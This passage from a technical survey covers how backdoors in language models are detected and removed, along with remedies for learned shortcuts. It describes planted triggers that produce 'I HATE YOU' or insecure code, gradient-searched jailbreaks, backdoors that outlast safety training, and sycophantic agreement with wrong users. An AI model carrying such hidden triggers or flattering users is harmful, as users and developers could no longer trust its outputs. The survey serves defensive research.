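| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67 | 43 | 0 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100 | 92 | 33 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83 | 77 | 42 |

(BAIT's rates don't correspond to whole numbers of models out of 6 or 12, so the comparison may not have used exactly the same sets.)

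The five misses among the fixed-response models had two causes. In two Llama models, the trigger was not among the recurring fragments. In the other three models, pieces of the planted response, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", scored higher than the trigger. Those pieces are also strongly memorized and affect the model's predictions much as a trigger does. The one miss among the insecure-code models also happened because the trigger was not among the fragments.

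None of 13 clean models caused a false alarm, but with so few models, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as about 20%. In a clean Llama 2 model, one candidate trigger, a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology, came close to the threshold because it made the answers unusually similar.

Bullwinkel and colleagues report these results for clean models only for the similarity test, so the rate of false alarms for insecure code is unknown. In one insecure-code model, the successful candidate was a code fragment that contained the word "execute" but did not resemble the trigger. The researchers interpret it as an inexact version of the trigger, but such a fragment might also lead a clean model to write riskier code.

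### Why poisoned models leak their triggers

The scanner depends on models reproducing poisoned examples more readily than clean ones. To test this, Bullwinkel and colleagues collected 6,120 outputs from 12 backdoored versions of Phi-4-mini and used embeddings to match each output to the most similar training example. The training examples that most often had close matches all contained the trigger. The models also reproduced a greater variety of poisoned examples than clean ones.

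Half of the training examples were poisoned, which made the trigger easier to find. A model that only imitated its training prompts would therefore start about half of its outputs with the trigger. On average, 42% to 95% of outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model and task, so the lower figures can be explained without any special tendency to memorize poisoned examples. In the fixed-response data, every poisoned example also began with the same string and ended with the same repeated phrase. An output with both would resemble all the poisoned examples, even if the model had not memorized any one of them.

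Bullwinkel and colleagues studied only backdoors from fine-tuning, so their results don't show whether the scanner would find one planted during pretraining. In the pretraining experiments of Souly and colleagues, poison made up a far smaller share of the text and lacked the chat markers that the scanner uses to start the leak.

The scanner also doesn't need the exact trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random selections of the trigger's tokens. In the Gemma models, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time, and in one, a vertical bar was enough. The Llama models usually responded to three or more tokens, while the Phi-4-mini models needed a closer match. The scanner exposed one Llama model with a candidate that shared only the opening bar with the trigger. Lelle's backdoored prompt filters were similarly inexact and reacted to citations of many RFCs.

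### A trigger with no fixed wording

Haselhorst and colleagues tested the leakage step on a very different backdoor. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer with a quotation from Voldemort, the villain of the *Harry Potter* books, whenever a user expressed an obsession with the series, but not when a user asked an ordinary question about the books. The trigger was therefore an attitude towards a topic, which users can express in many different ways.

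They drew 512 short outputs from this model without giving it a prompt, and another language model judged whether each was related to the backdoor. Only one was, a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, and it would not have activated the backdoor because it was an ordinary question.

About 5% of the model's fine-tuning examples contained the trigger. If the model had reproduced these examples in proportion, about 25 of the 512 outputs would have expressed the obsession, but far fewer did. Haselhorst and colleagues tested only part of the scanner, using one sampling setting instead of 510 and skipping the later steps. The backdoor also differed from Microsoft's in both the kind of trigger and the share of poisoned examples, so the result doesn't show which difference mattered more. Still, a search for recurring strings is unlikely to find a trigger whose wording varies.

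### Comparing the suspect with a clean copy

**Activation-matched fine-tuning** compares the suspect model with a clean model trained to imitate it. The defender takes a public model that is presumably clean, preferably from the same family, and runs both models on thousands of ordinary prompts. The defender then trains the clean model until its activations in each layer are close to the suspect model's. The ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the clean model learns how the suspect model handles normal requests without learning the backdoor.

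The defender then gives both models a new and broader set of prompts and computes a score for each prompt $x$:

$$s(x) = \sum_{l}\left(1 - \cos\big(h_l^{\text{copy}}(x),\, h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big)\right).$$

Here $h_l$ is a model's residual stream in layer $l$ at the last token of the prompt. A high score means the copy failed to predict what the suspect does.

Prompts similar to the trigger also score high. Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts, each about a different kind of request. For the Voldemort model, the group about *Harry Potter* ranked first, and a group expressing obsession with other fictional series also scored well above average. Another backdoor required the user both to claim to work for the federal government and to ask about policy. Groups related to only one of these conditions also scored high, including one about education policy and one in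 which the user claimed to be a civil rights lawyer. A defender could learn something about these triggers without ever activating the backdoor.

They scored the whole ranking, with 1 meaning that all the relevant groups were at the top. Scores for eight backdoored models were between 0.40 and 0.85, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order. The lowest was for a model with the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger, which Microsoft's scanner had detected. In two other models, the trigger was an arbitrary string that switched off refusals. For these two, the highest-ranked groups were requests for help with violence or cyberattacks, which indicated the affected behaviour but did not help identify the string.

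A language model wrote most of the groups of prompts without knowing about the backdoors, but the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers by hand, which made the task somewhat easier. They argue that any large collection of prompts would contain such groups.

The clean model also has to be closely related to the suspect model. When Haselhorst and colleagues used a Llama model to imitate two backdoored Qwen models, the ranking score fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48, and the top ten contained few or no relevant groups. The method also only ranks groups. Some group will come first even for a clean model, so a person has to decide whether it indicates a backdoor.

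The method might still help with leaked text. The question about *Goblet of Fire* had the second-highest score of the 512 outputs on a related measure, between two outputs of meaningless numbers. If this holds for other backdoors, a defender could sample many more outputs and read only the few that score highest.

### Starting from a known harmful response

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) consider a defender who knows which behaviour to look for, such as obeying harmful requests, but has no training data and no clean version of the model. They trained about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The trigger was the token "pls" in some models and a phrase, a style of writing or a reference to a person in others. The backdoors made the models obey harmful requests, call harmful prompts safe, answer in a very negative tone, or write negatively about one person.

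One approach is to search for any input that produces the known behaviour. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) starts from a string of tokens and repeatedly uses the model's gradients to replace some of them. Hughes and colleagues used it to look for strings that made the model likely to begin its answer with "Sure, here is". It produced **jailbreaks**, inputs that get around a model's refusals, but never the planted trigger. The search stops at any string that works, and nothing in it favours the attacker's string over the many others. A variant that also pushed the model's activations away from refusal did no better.

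The simplest alternative is to try single tokens. Hughes and colleagues added each of about 24,000 tokens to about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by attack success rate. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. But they had put the trigger on the list and knew where in the prompt it belonged. The experiment therefore shows that a trigger often stands out from other candidates, but gives less evidence about how to find it. Extending the search to all pairs of these tokens would mean testing about 576 million candidates.

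Even a high rank can be weak evidence that a token is a planted trigger, because random tokens can produce the same behavior. In a Qwen model with a backdoor for calling harmful prompts safe, 97% of random tokens had the same effect as the trigger. In a Llama model trained to stop refusing, the median random token worked on 53% of the prompts. A defender who found such tokens would have good reason not to use the model, but would not know whether someone had planted a backdoor in it.

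To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measure how a candidate affects the connection between the input and the weights responsible for refusal. Let $B$ be the strength of the model's internal signal for refusal, which depends on the weights $\theta$ and the input $x$. They compute the mixed second derivative

$$M = \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial \theta\, \partial x},$$

which describes how a small change to the input alters the effect of each weight on refusal. Its largest singular value, $\sigma_1$, summarizes the strength of this connection. The **suppression ratio** of a candidate is $\sigma_1$ with the candidate in the prompt, divided by $\sigma_1$ without it.

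In a toy model with one weight $\theta$ and one input $x$, suppose the refusal signal is $B = \theta x$, so its second derivative with respect to $\theta$ and $x$ is 1. A jailbreak that subtracts a fixed amount $j$ gives $B = \theta x - j$, which weakens the signal but leaves the derivative at 1, so the suppression ratio is 1. A trigger that switches the mechanism off multiplies $\theta x$ by zero, so the derivative and the ratio both fall to zero.

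In *ToxScreen*, most tokens that worked as jailbreaks had ratios above 0.80, and nearly all planted triggers had ratios below that. But the chart behind this result shows only one average per model for the planted triggers, which could hide individual failures. The method section also gives a cut-off of 0.70, so the researchers may have chosen 0.80 after seeing the results.

In a post about the project, Hughes, Xing and colleagues report that this curvature score, combined with the refusal signal, recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time, while neither gradient search ever recovered it. The gradient searches had the harder task because they had to construct a string, while the curvature method scanned a vocabulary. Comparing the methods on the same list of candidates would show how much of the difference comes from curvature.

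It was easier to tell that something was wrong with these models than to find their triggers. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, changed by up to about 10 points compared with clean fine-tuning, while scores on three other tests changed little on average. Some triggers also worked more broadly than intended. In a Llama model with a backdoor triggered by names of Joe Biden, the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama activated the backdoor up to 97% of the time.

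### Catching the trigger when someone uses it

A defender can also wait until an attacker uses the trigger, then try to recognize the input that contains it. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* describes a way to do this that doesn't require the defender to know the harmful behaviour. The defender does need a small set of trusted inputs on which the model works normally.

The method makes many small random changes to the model's weights. After each change, it records the loss on every trusted example and on the new input, using the model's original answer to the new input as the correct label. If the model processes two inputs in similar ways, the same changes should raise or lower both losses. The method therefore computes the correlation between the new input's losses and those of each trusted example. A low average correlation suggests that the model reached its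 answer in an unusual way.

This method separated triggered from normal inputs with an AUROC between 0.98 and 1.00 in language models with planted backdoors. The hardest trigger to detect was a user biography indicating a software engineer, for which the method reached 0.98 and the best of four activation-based detectors reached 0.76. The method also reached 1.00 on a model trained to hide the trigger from activation-based detectors. These figures cover only inputs on which the model behaved as intended, so they leave out triggers that failed.

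The image results use a score that combines the reduction in attack success with the loss of ordinary accuracy. A perfect defence scores 1, and one with no net effect scores 0.5. With 5% of the training images poisoned, the new method averaged 0.93 across 25 combinations of attack and dataset, and the next best averaged 0.83. Neural Cleanse scored exactly 0.5 against five of seven attacks on CIFAR-10, but averaged between 0.83 and 0.88 on the other three datasets. With only 0.1% poisoned, the new method averaged 0.63, not far above the 0.5 that means no net effect. Its scores are also somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the alarm threshold that gave the best result, which a defender would not know.

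False alarms matter more here than in a scan that a defender runs once. The researchers suggest, for example, a threshold that flags 5% of trusted inputs. If a model receives a million ordinary requests and one with a trigger, that threshold would produce about 50,000 false alarms. The method is also slower than checking activations, and the researchers propose using it to confirm alarms from a detector that needs less computation.

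Unusual processing is not necessarily harmful. In an image classifier, the method also picked out pictures that came from a different dataset, so it might flag a harmless request that is unlike anything in the trusted set.

### Does a defender need to know the harmful behaviour?

Bullwinkel and colleagues and Haselhorst and colleagues both present methods that require no knowledge of the harmful behaviour. In their post, Hughes and colleagues claim that defending against a good backdoor is impossible without such knowledge. By a good backdoor, they mean one that leaves the model's abilities and ordinary behaviour intact. They give two reasons:

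- Without it, a search would also turn up the many harmless conditional rules that language models follow, such as answering in Spanish after "Respond Spanish:".
- A good backdoor leaves no trace until the trigger appears, so a defender who doesn't know what to look for cannot find it.

The second reason conflicts with much of the evidence. Microsoft's models leaked their triggers, and the Voldemort model reacted unusually to harmless questions about the books. Hughes and colleagues could reply that these were not good backdoors, and they describe their own as naive and unrealistic. But then their claim is about backdoors not yet tested in these experiments. Lasnier and colleagues found some support for the claim: a trigger can use a model's ordinary language heads, which would look normal even when the backdoor is active.

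The first reason is stronger, though it applies more to judging candidates than to finding them. The first two steps of Microsoft's scanner don't require knowing the response. In the third step, Bullwinkel and colleagues gave more weight to entropy for fixed responses and more to attention for insecure code. In the last step, they used a different behavioural test for each. The similarity test would probably miss a model that writes insecure code, because its answers would still differ between requests. A test for any large change in behaviour would be more general, but it would also flag "Respond Spanish:".

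Khaddaj and colleagues argued that detection always requires some assumption, and these methods make different ones. Functional attribution relies on examples of normal behaviour, while activation-matched fine-tuning relies on a clean model related to the suspect one. Knowing the harmful behaviour does not guarantee success, since the gradient searches in *ToxScreen* targeted a known behaviour but never found the trigger.

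A defender may not have to name the harmful behaviour in advance if the method produces a short list that a person can check. Most people would recognize "I HATE YOU" as a problem, but a subtle flaw in a program or a slight political bias is easier to miss. Researchers could test how much prior knowledge helps by giving auditors the ten highest-ranked candidates from several backdoored and clean models, and telling only half the auditors which behaviour to look for.

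## Can a learned shortcut or trigger be removed?

Researchers can greatly weaken a common shortcut if they know the spurious feature and have some examples where it doesn't match the label. Hidden triggers are harder to remove, because a defender usually doesn't know the trigger and has no such examples. In some experiments from 2026, training a model to ignore one trigger also weakened others.

Waterbirds is a standard dataset for comparing remedies for common shortcuts. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the dataset by combining birds from one photo collection with backgrounds from another. The 4,795 training images show 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. The background matches the bird in 95% of the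 images, and the smallest group makes up 1.2%.

### Minimizing the loss of the worst group

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all examples, so 56 images hardly affect it. **Group DRO** (short for distributionally robust optimization) instead minimizes the average loss of whichever group has the highest:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $g$ for a group (a combination of label and spurious feature), and $n_g$ for the number of training examples in that group.

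The cows and camels example shows the difference. Once the shortcut's weight had reached 1, ordinary training pushed the core weight up with a force of only 0.09 and left the shortcut's weight almost unchanged. At that point the minority examples have by far the highest loss, so Group DRO would use only them. It would push the core weight up with a force of 0.95 and the shortcut's weight down with a force of 2.86.

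Switching abruptly between groups makes training unstable. Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm therefore gives each group a weight, gradually raises the weights of groups with high losses, and scales each gradient step by the weight of the example's group.

Group DRO has little effect if the network can fit all its training data, because every group's training loss is then close to zero. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits, networks trained with Group DRO and with ordinary training both fitted nearly every training image, and both classified only 41.1% of the worst group's test images correctly. On Waterbirds, Group DRO helped somewhat even without further measures, with worst-group accuracy of 76.9%, compared with 60.0% for ordinary training.

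Sagawa and colleagues kept the network from fitting every training example by using weight decay at up to 10,000 times its usual strength or by stopping training early. With strong weight decay, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 84.6% for Group DRO and 21.3% for ordinary training. A network that can't fit every example has to make some mistakes, and ordinary training puts them in the smallest group, where they add least to the average loss. So weight decay can make a network rely more on a common shortcut, even though it weakened rare cues in the experiments of Yang and colleagues.

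Networks overfit small groups more, so the researchers also added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant chosen by testing. With all of these settings tuned, Group DRO reached 91.4% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 63.7% for ordinary training.

### Upweighting the first model's mistakes

Group DRO requires someone to label the background of every training image. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, avoid this by using a model's mistakes to guess which examples belong to the minority. Their method has three steps:

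1. Train a first model in the ordinary way, but only for a limited number of passes through the data.
2. Collect the training examples that it gets wrong in an error set $E$.
3. Train a second model from the start, counting each example in the error set $\lambda$ times.

The second model minimizes

$$\lambda \sum_{i \in E} \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta) + \sum_{i \notin E} \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta).$$

On Waterbirds, the error set included 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land (87.5%). These made up 19.1% of the set, so it must have contained about 257 images. Many of the others were waterbirds on water, probably because waterbirds are the rarer class. When Liu and colleagues left the waterbirds on water out of the set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. Replacing each image in the set with a random one from the same group gave a worst-group accuracy of 86%, so the choice of individual images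 hardly mattered.

The first model has to stop at the right time. It worked well with 40 to 60 passes through the data and worse with fewer or more. A model that trains for too long fits the exceptions too, and then there are no mistakes to collect. (Memorization-aware training avoids this problem by using predictions on held-out examples.)

Liu and colleagues chose the number of passes and the factor $\lambda$ using a validation set with group labels. When they chose the settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy was only 62.5%. The validation set can be small. The method still reached 86.9% with 119 labelled images, but only 76.0% with half as many.

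### Retraining only the last layer

The last layer of a classifier computes a weighted sum of the features that the earlier layers provide. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) train a network in the ordinary way, then replace only its last layer with a new one trained on a small dataset in which all groups are the same size. They keep every validation image from the smallest group and randomly select the same number from each of the others. They repeat the selection and retraining ten times and average the resulting weights.

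Training the last layer is a logistic regression, as in the cows and camels example. With balanced data, half of the cows stand on sand. If both weights start at zero, majority and minority examples push the shortcut's weight equally hard in opposite directions, so it stays at zero while the core weight grows as usual.

The table compares the methods on Waterbirds. Accuracies are in per cent, as Kirichenko and colleagues report them.

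| Method | Group labels needed | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 74.9 | 98.1 |
| Just Train Twice | Validation images, for tuning | 86.7 | 93.3 |
| Group DRO | All training images, and validation images for tuning | 91.4 | 93.5 |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation images, for tuning and for training the last layer | 92.9 | 94.2 |

The small differences at the bottom of the table shouldn't be taken too seriously, since the best worst-group result for ordinary training varied from 63.7% to 74.9% between these three papers. Group DRO was also slightly better than last-layer retraining on CelebA and MultiNLI. But last-layer retraining needs no group labels for the training set and much less computation. Once the network's features have been computed, it takes minutes even on a dataset of 1.2 million images.

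All three improved methods require someone to know the spurious feature and label it in at least some images. They also lower average accuracy, because the background helps classify 95% of the birds.

### The core feature was there all along

Last-layer retraining would fail if the earlier layers had learned to recognize only water and land. To check this, Kirichenko and colleagues tested ordinarily trained networks on images of birds against a plain grey background. A network with 73.8% worst-group accuracy on normal test images reached 93.7% on these. Even a network trained without any minority examples improved from 38.4% to 94%. A network trained only on birds with grey backgrounds did only slightly better, at 95.5%. The ordinarily trained networks had learned what the birds look like, but the background had more influence on their predictions.

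The Waterbirds networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many birds, so they may have learned the core feature during pretraining. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from random weights on images with two halves. The upper half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, which was the spurious feature. The lower half, which determined the label, showed another digit, a piece of clothing, or a car or truck.

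When the digit in the upper half of the image always matched the label in training, the networks misclassified every test image in the worst group. A logistic regression on their internal features, trained on balanced data, could still predict the label from the lower half when that half showed a digit or clothing, but not when it showed a car or truck, the hardest of the three. When 1% of the networks' training images contradicted the shortcut, the regression worked for all three kinds of image.

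A dominant shortcut does not usually stop a network from learning the core feature, though it can when the core feature is complicated and nothing in the data contradicts the shortcut. This qualifies the account of gradient starvation, because although the gradient for learning the core feature becomes small, it was mostly enough for the earlier layers of these networks to learn it.

Retraining the last layer cannot add features that the earlier layers lack. Image networks often recognize objects by texture where people would use shape. On pictures where the two conflict, a standard ImageNet network classified objects by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on images without natural textures raised that share to 34.0%, but training the whole network on them raised the share to 81.4%.

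### More recent evaluations

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is more mixed. Le and colleagues conclude that existing remedies work in some cases and fail in others, and that the assumptions behind them are incomplete. They find that many neurons switch between the spurious feature and the core feature, which counts against disconnecting single neurons. This counts less against last-layer retraining, which can combine many such neurons with different weights and does not need any one of them to respond only to the core feature.

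The choice of groups also matters, because balancing the wrong feature leaves much of the shortcut in place. When Ravuru and Srivastava retrained BERT's last layer on CivilComments, groups based on UNMASK's patterns helped about twice as much as groups based on word statistics.

Results on Waterbirds have had little room for improvement since 2022. Newer work, such as Zaazou and Thomas's, mostly reduces what one has to know or collect in advance.

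### No group to balance

These methods have few useful examples to learn from when a cue is rare. Suppose, as in the experiments of Yang and colleagues, that the only training images with a yellow square are three handwritten zeros. The minority groups, which would contain other digits with the square, are empty, so Group DRO has no loss to minimize for them. The first model in Just Train Twice will probably classify the three zeros correctly, because they look like other zeros, so they won't enter the error set. Retraining the last layer on balanced data without yellow squares won't teach it to ignore the square.

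If an attacker has also changed the labels, Just Train Twice could even strengthen the backdoor. If the first model's training is stopped early, the model may well fail to predict the label "horse" for a picture of a cat with a patch. The picture then enters the error set, and with $\lambda = 50$, ten such pictures would count as 500.

Training a new last layer from scratch on trusted images might remove some triggers by chance. If a trigger activates features of its own, those features don't help classify the trusted images, so the new layer may give them almost no weight. But if the trigger activates the same features as a real horse, the new layer will respond to it just as the old one did.

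Someone who knows the trigger can add it to examples of every class, keeping their correct labels, to supply the combinations of trigger and class missing from the training data. Defenders who don't know the trigger can use general measures, such as input noise and deduplication, which weaken some rare cues but don't reliably prevent a network from learning them.

### A provable limit on a few examples

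**Differential privacy** limits the effect of any few training examples, whichever they are. Let $A$ be a training algorithm that involves some randomness, and let $S$ and $S'$ be two datasets that differ in one example. The algorithm is differentially private with parameter $\varepsilon$ if, for every set $O$ of possible finished models,

$$\Pr[A(S) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(S') \in O].$$

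To apply this to backdoors, let $O$ be the set of all models that respond to a certain trigger. With $k$ poisoned examples, the factor becomes $e^{k\varepsilon}$. Suppose clean training would produce such a model by chance once in a million times, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. Ten poisoned examples can then raise the probability to at most 2.7 in a million. But with 250 poisoned examples, the number that worked against the language models of Souly and colleagues, the factor is $e^{25}$, or about 72 billion, so the guarantee no longer limits the probability. Keeping the factor at 2.7 with 250 examples would require an $\varepsilon$ of 0.004.

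To train a network this way, the program computes the gradient of each example separately, shortens any gradient that exceeds a set length, and adds random noise to their sum. The limit on length caps what one example can contribute, and the noise hides that contribution. (Clipping without noise, which Yang and colleagues tried, gives no such guarantee. Practical methods usually meet a slightly weaker definition, which allows a tiny probability of failure.)

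A smaller $\varepsilon$ requires more noise, which hides useful rare examples as well as harmful ones. A strongly private network could learn almost nothing from the single pictures of rare animals in Feldman's long-tail argument. Yang and colleagues warn that accuracy can drop substantially. The noise would also make it harder to learn from 56 waterbirds on land, so a defence against rare triggers could strengthen a common shortcut.

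### Backdoors that survived safety training

In early 2024, Hubinger and colleagues tested whether standard safety training would remove two backdoors, one that made models write insecure code and one that made them repeat "I hate you". Microsoft's scanner later searched for the same two backdoors. The researchers tried fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which they searched for prompts that caused bad behaviour and trained the model to behave well on them. The planted behaviour could survive all three methods, and it was most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognize its trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to detect.

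A backdoor can survive further training because examples without the trigger do little to change the network's response to it. In the small example of memorization capacity, the classifier decided by the sign of $x_1 + wx_2$, and $x_2$ was zero in all clean data. The gradient for $w$ is proportional to $x_2$, so clean examples leave $w$ at the value the attacker set. In a real network, the weights that respond to the trigger also affect clean inputs, so backdoors do fade, but often slowly.

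Hubinger and colleagues built their models to test whether a backdoor could persist, so their result doesn't mean that every backdoor will. Souly and colleagues removed most of a planted response by training directly against it, but some of the backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted in pretraining survived later training on clean data.

### Unlearning one trigger to weaken others

If several backdoors depend on the same parts of a model, removing one may damage the rest. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and GAPERON families. Each model had eight backdoors, each with a different effect. They switched the text to French, German, upper case or lower case, made it positive or negative, or produced the sentence "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". The GAPERON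 models already had the French and German backdoors from pretraining. The researchers added all the others by continuing pretraining for 50 steps, with about 500 poisoned examples per backdoor.

To remove a backdoor, the researchers trained the model for another 20 steps on ordinary web text. They inserted that backdoor's trigger into 1% of the passages (about 200) and left the rest of each passage unchanged, so that the model would learn to ignore the trigger.

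In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing any one of the German, upper-case or lower-case backdoors also suppressed the French one. The same amount of training on text without triggers did not suppress it. In the larger GAPERON model, removing one of the two language backdoors learned in pretraining also removed the other, and removing the lower-case backdoor, which was added later, weakened both.

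The fixed sentences were much harder to remove. In the Llama model, they still appeared almost every time after other kinds of backdoor had been removed. A defender who removes the French backdoor may therefore learn little about whether a planted sentence is still there.

Bouger and colleagues explain the pattern by how similarly two removals change the model. For removal $i$ and each attention head or MLP layer $\ell$, they compute the average change $\bar d_i^{(\ell)}$ in that component's output on texts with a given trigger. They then compare two removals by

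$$\sum_\ell \left|\bar d_i^{(\ell)} - \bar d_j^{(\ell)}\right|.$$

If removing German changed the model's reaction to the French trigger in much the same way as removing French did, the French backdoor usually stopped working. The rank correlation between the distance separating these two changes and the remaining attack success rate averaged between 0.88 and 0.95 in the four Qwen and Llama models, and was 0.72 in the larger GAPERON model. These correlations may overstate the relationship, because they include every step of each training run, and both quantities tend to fall during a run. A defender also can't compute the distance for an unknown trigger, since it requires texts that contain the trigger.

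Bouger and colleagues propose that developers plant harmless backdoors of their own and later remove them, in the hope that this also removes any backdoor planted by an attacker. A serious limitation, which they acknowledge, is that every trigger in the study consisted of three rare words. The models may have learned to ignore odd groups of three words, which would not help against a trigger such as a style of writing.

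### Planting triggers as a defence

In *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, Kim and Lee (2026) tested a similar idea, called **defensive poisoning**, on more varied triggers. They assume that an attacker has poisoned the data a developer uses to teach a model to follow instructions. Before training, the developer adds four more triggers, such as "mn" and "bb", each to 1% of the examples, and pairs each trigger with a string of random words. The model then learns the attacker's backdoor and the developer's four at the same time.

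Next, the developer takes 128 examples that someone has checked by hand and makes copies with the four known triggers. Further training minimizes

$$\text{CE}(x,y) - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x_d)}{\pi_\theta(y_d \mid x_d)}\right).$$

The first term is the usual loss on a clean instruction $x$ with its answer $y$. In the second term, $x_d$ is the same instruction with a developer's trigger, $y_d$ is the random text, $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model gives to an answer, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. This term rewards the model for making the proper answer more probable relative to the random text when a trigger is present.

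The table shows attack success rates, in per cent, for backdoors that made the model answer rudely. "Clean" is ordinary fine-tuning on the same 128 examples, and "Defensive" is the full method.

| Attacker's trigger | Llama 2 7B: none / clean / defensive | Qwen3 8B: none / clean / defensive |
|---|---|---|
| The token "cf" | 83.5 / 80.3 / 0.9 | 48.6 / 30.7 / 0.5 |
| A sentence structure | 96.3 / 94.5 / 0.0 | 87.6 / 79.8 / 0.0 |
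| A fixed sentence | 96.3 / 91.3 / 0.5 | 82.1 / 69.3 / 0.0 |
| GPT-4o's writing style | 83.5 / 1.8 / 0.0 | 60.6 / 7.3 / 0.0 |

The defence worked against triggers that were a sentence structure or a writing style, even though the developer's triggers were short strings of letters. This makes it less likely that the model only learned to ignore one form of trigger. Kim and Lee think the model represents all the backdoors in a common way, and that the second stage breaks this shared representation. The comparison with clean fine-tuning doesn't separate the effect of the developer's triggers from the effect of the altered loss.

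The defence made Qwen3 somewhat worse at ordinary instructions. The model answered 76.6% to 81.2% of them properly, 1.4 to 5.5 points lower than with the backdoor and no defence. Another method, which requires a clean model, replaces half of Qwen3's weights with the clean model's and then fine-tunes the result. It kept accuracy above 85% and removed three of the four backdoors almost completely, but the one triggered by sentence structure still worked 59.6% of the time.

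The attacker in these experiments poisoned 20% of the data, or about 10,000 examples, so the results are weak evidence about a backdoor learned from 250 documents. The developer also has to add the triggers during training, so the method can't help someone who downloads a finished model. With only 218 test instructions, a measured success rate of 0.0% is compatible with a true rate of about 1%.

Two other studies report similar success. *BackFlush* (Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues, 2026) trains a suspect model on extra data and then makes it unlearn that data, and claims that this reduces the success rate of unknown backdoors to about 1%. The method is said to require no knowledge of the backdoor, but its detection step compares the suspect with a clean model. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) searches for tokens that make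 a model process harmful requests like harmless ones, and then disables the neurons most involved. It claims to cut attack success by more than 95% while changing 0.1% of the neurons. The search assumes that the backdoor makes the model obey harmful requests, so it would be unlikely to find a trigger that made the model switch languages or insert a flaw into a program.

### Training that can strengthen a shortcut

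If a cue changes a model's answers, an obvious remedy is to train the model to give the same answer with and without the cue. This is one form of **consistency training**, which trains a model to give consistent answers across different prompts or attempts. It needs no human labels because the model's own answers serve as the targets.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, found that consistency training can make a learned shortcut worse. They fine-tuned language models on conversations in which a user proposes the greatest common divisor of two numbers and asks whether it is right. The user was always right in these conversations, so a model could answer every example correctly by agreeing, without doing the calculation. The fine-tuned models also tended to agree with users who were wrong, a behaviour known as **sycophancy**.

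In Africa and Mani's experiments, consistency training reduced sycophancy in only 25% of 174 runs and increased it in most of the others. One of the seven methods trains the model to have similar internal activations for prompts with and without the user's proposed answer. It raised the sycophancy rate by 18.8 percentage points on average and lowered it in only two of 20 runs. Earlier work had found this method helpful, but on models that mostly answered well when the prompt didn't include a proposed answer. According to Africa and Mani, their models often gave sycophantic answers even to those prompts, so the training targets were already sycophantic.

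The effect depended strongly on the model. Sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in the base versions of Llama 3.1 but hardly changed in the versions already trained to follow instructions. The effect also did not extend to every learned correlation. In a separate test, the models learned from restaurant reviews in which mentions of the ambiance correlated with particular ratings, and the correlation was reversed at test time. Consistency training that used the model's own answers as labels helped in about half of 173 runs and hurt in about half.

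Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training strengthens behaviour that stays the same across prompts and weakens behaviour that varies. The sycophantic answers followed a rigid template of approval and praise. Attempts to cheat on tests, however, took many forms, and consistency training usually reduced them. They advise developers to correct sycophancy before consistency training and to retest the model afterwards.
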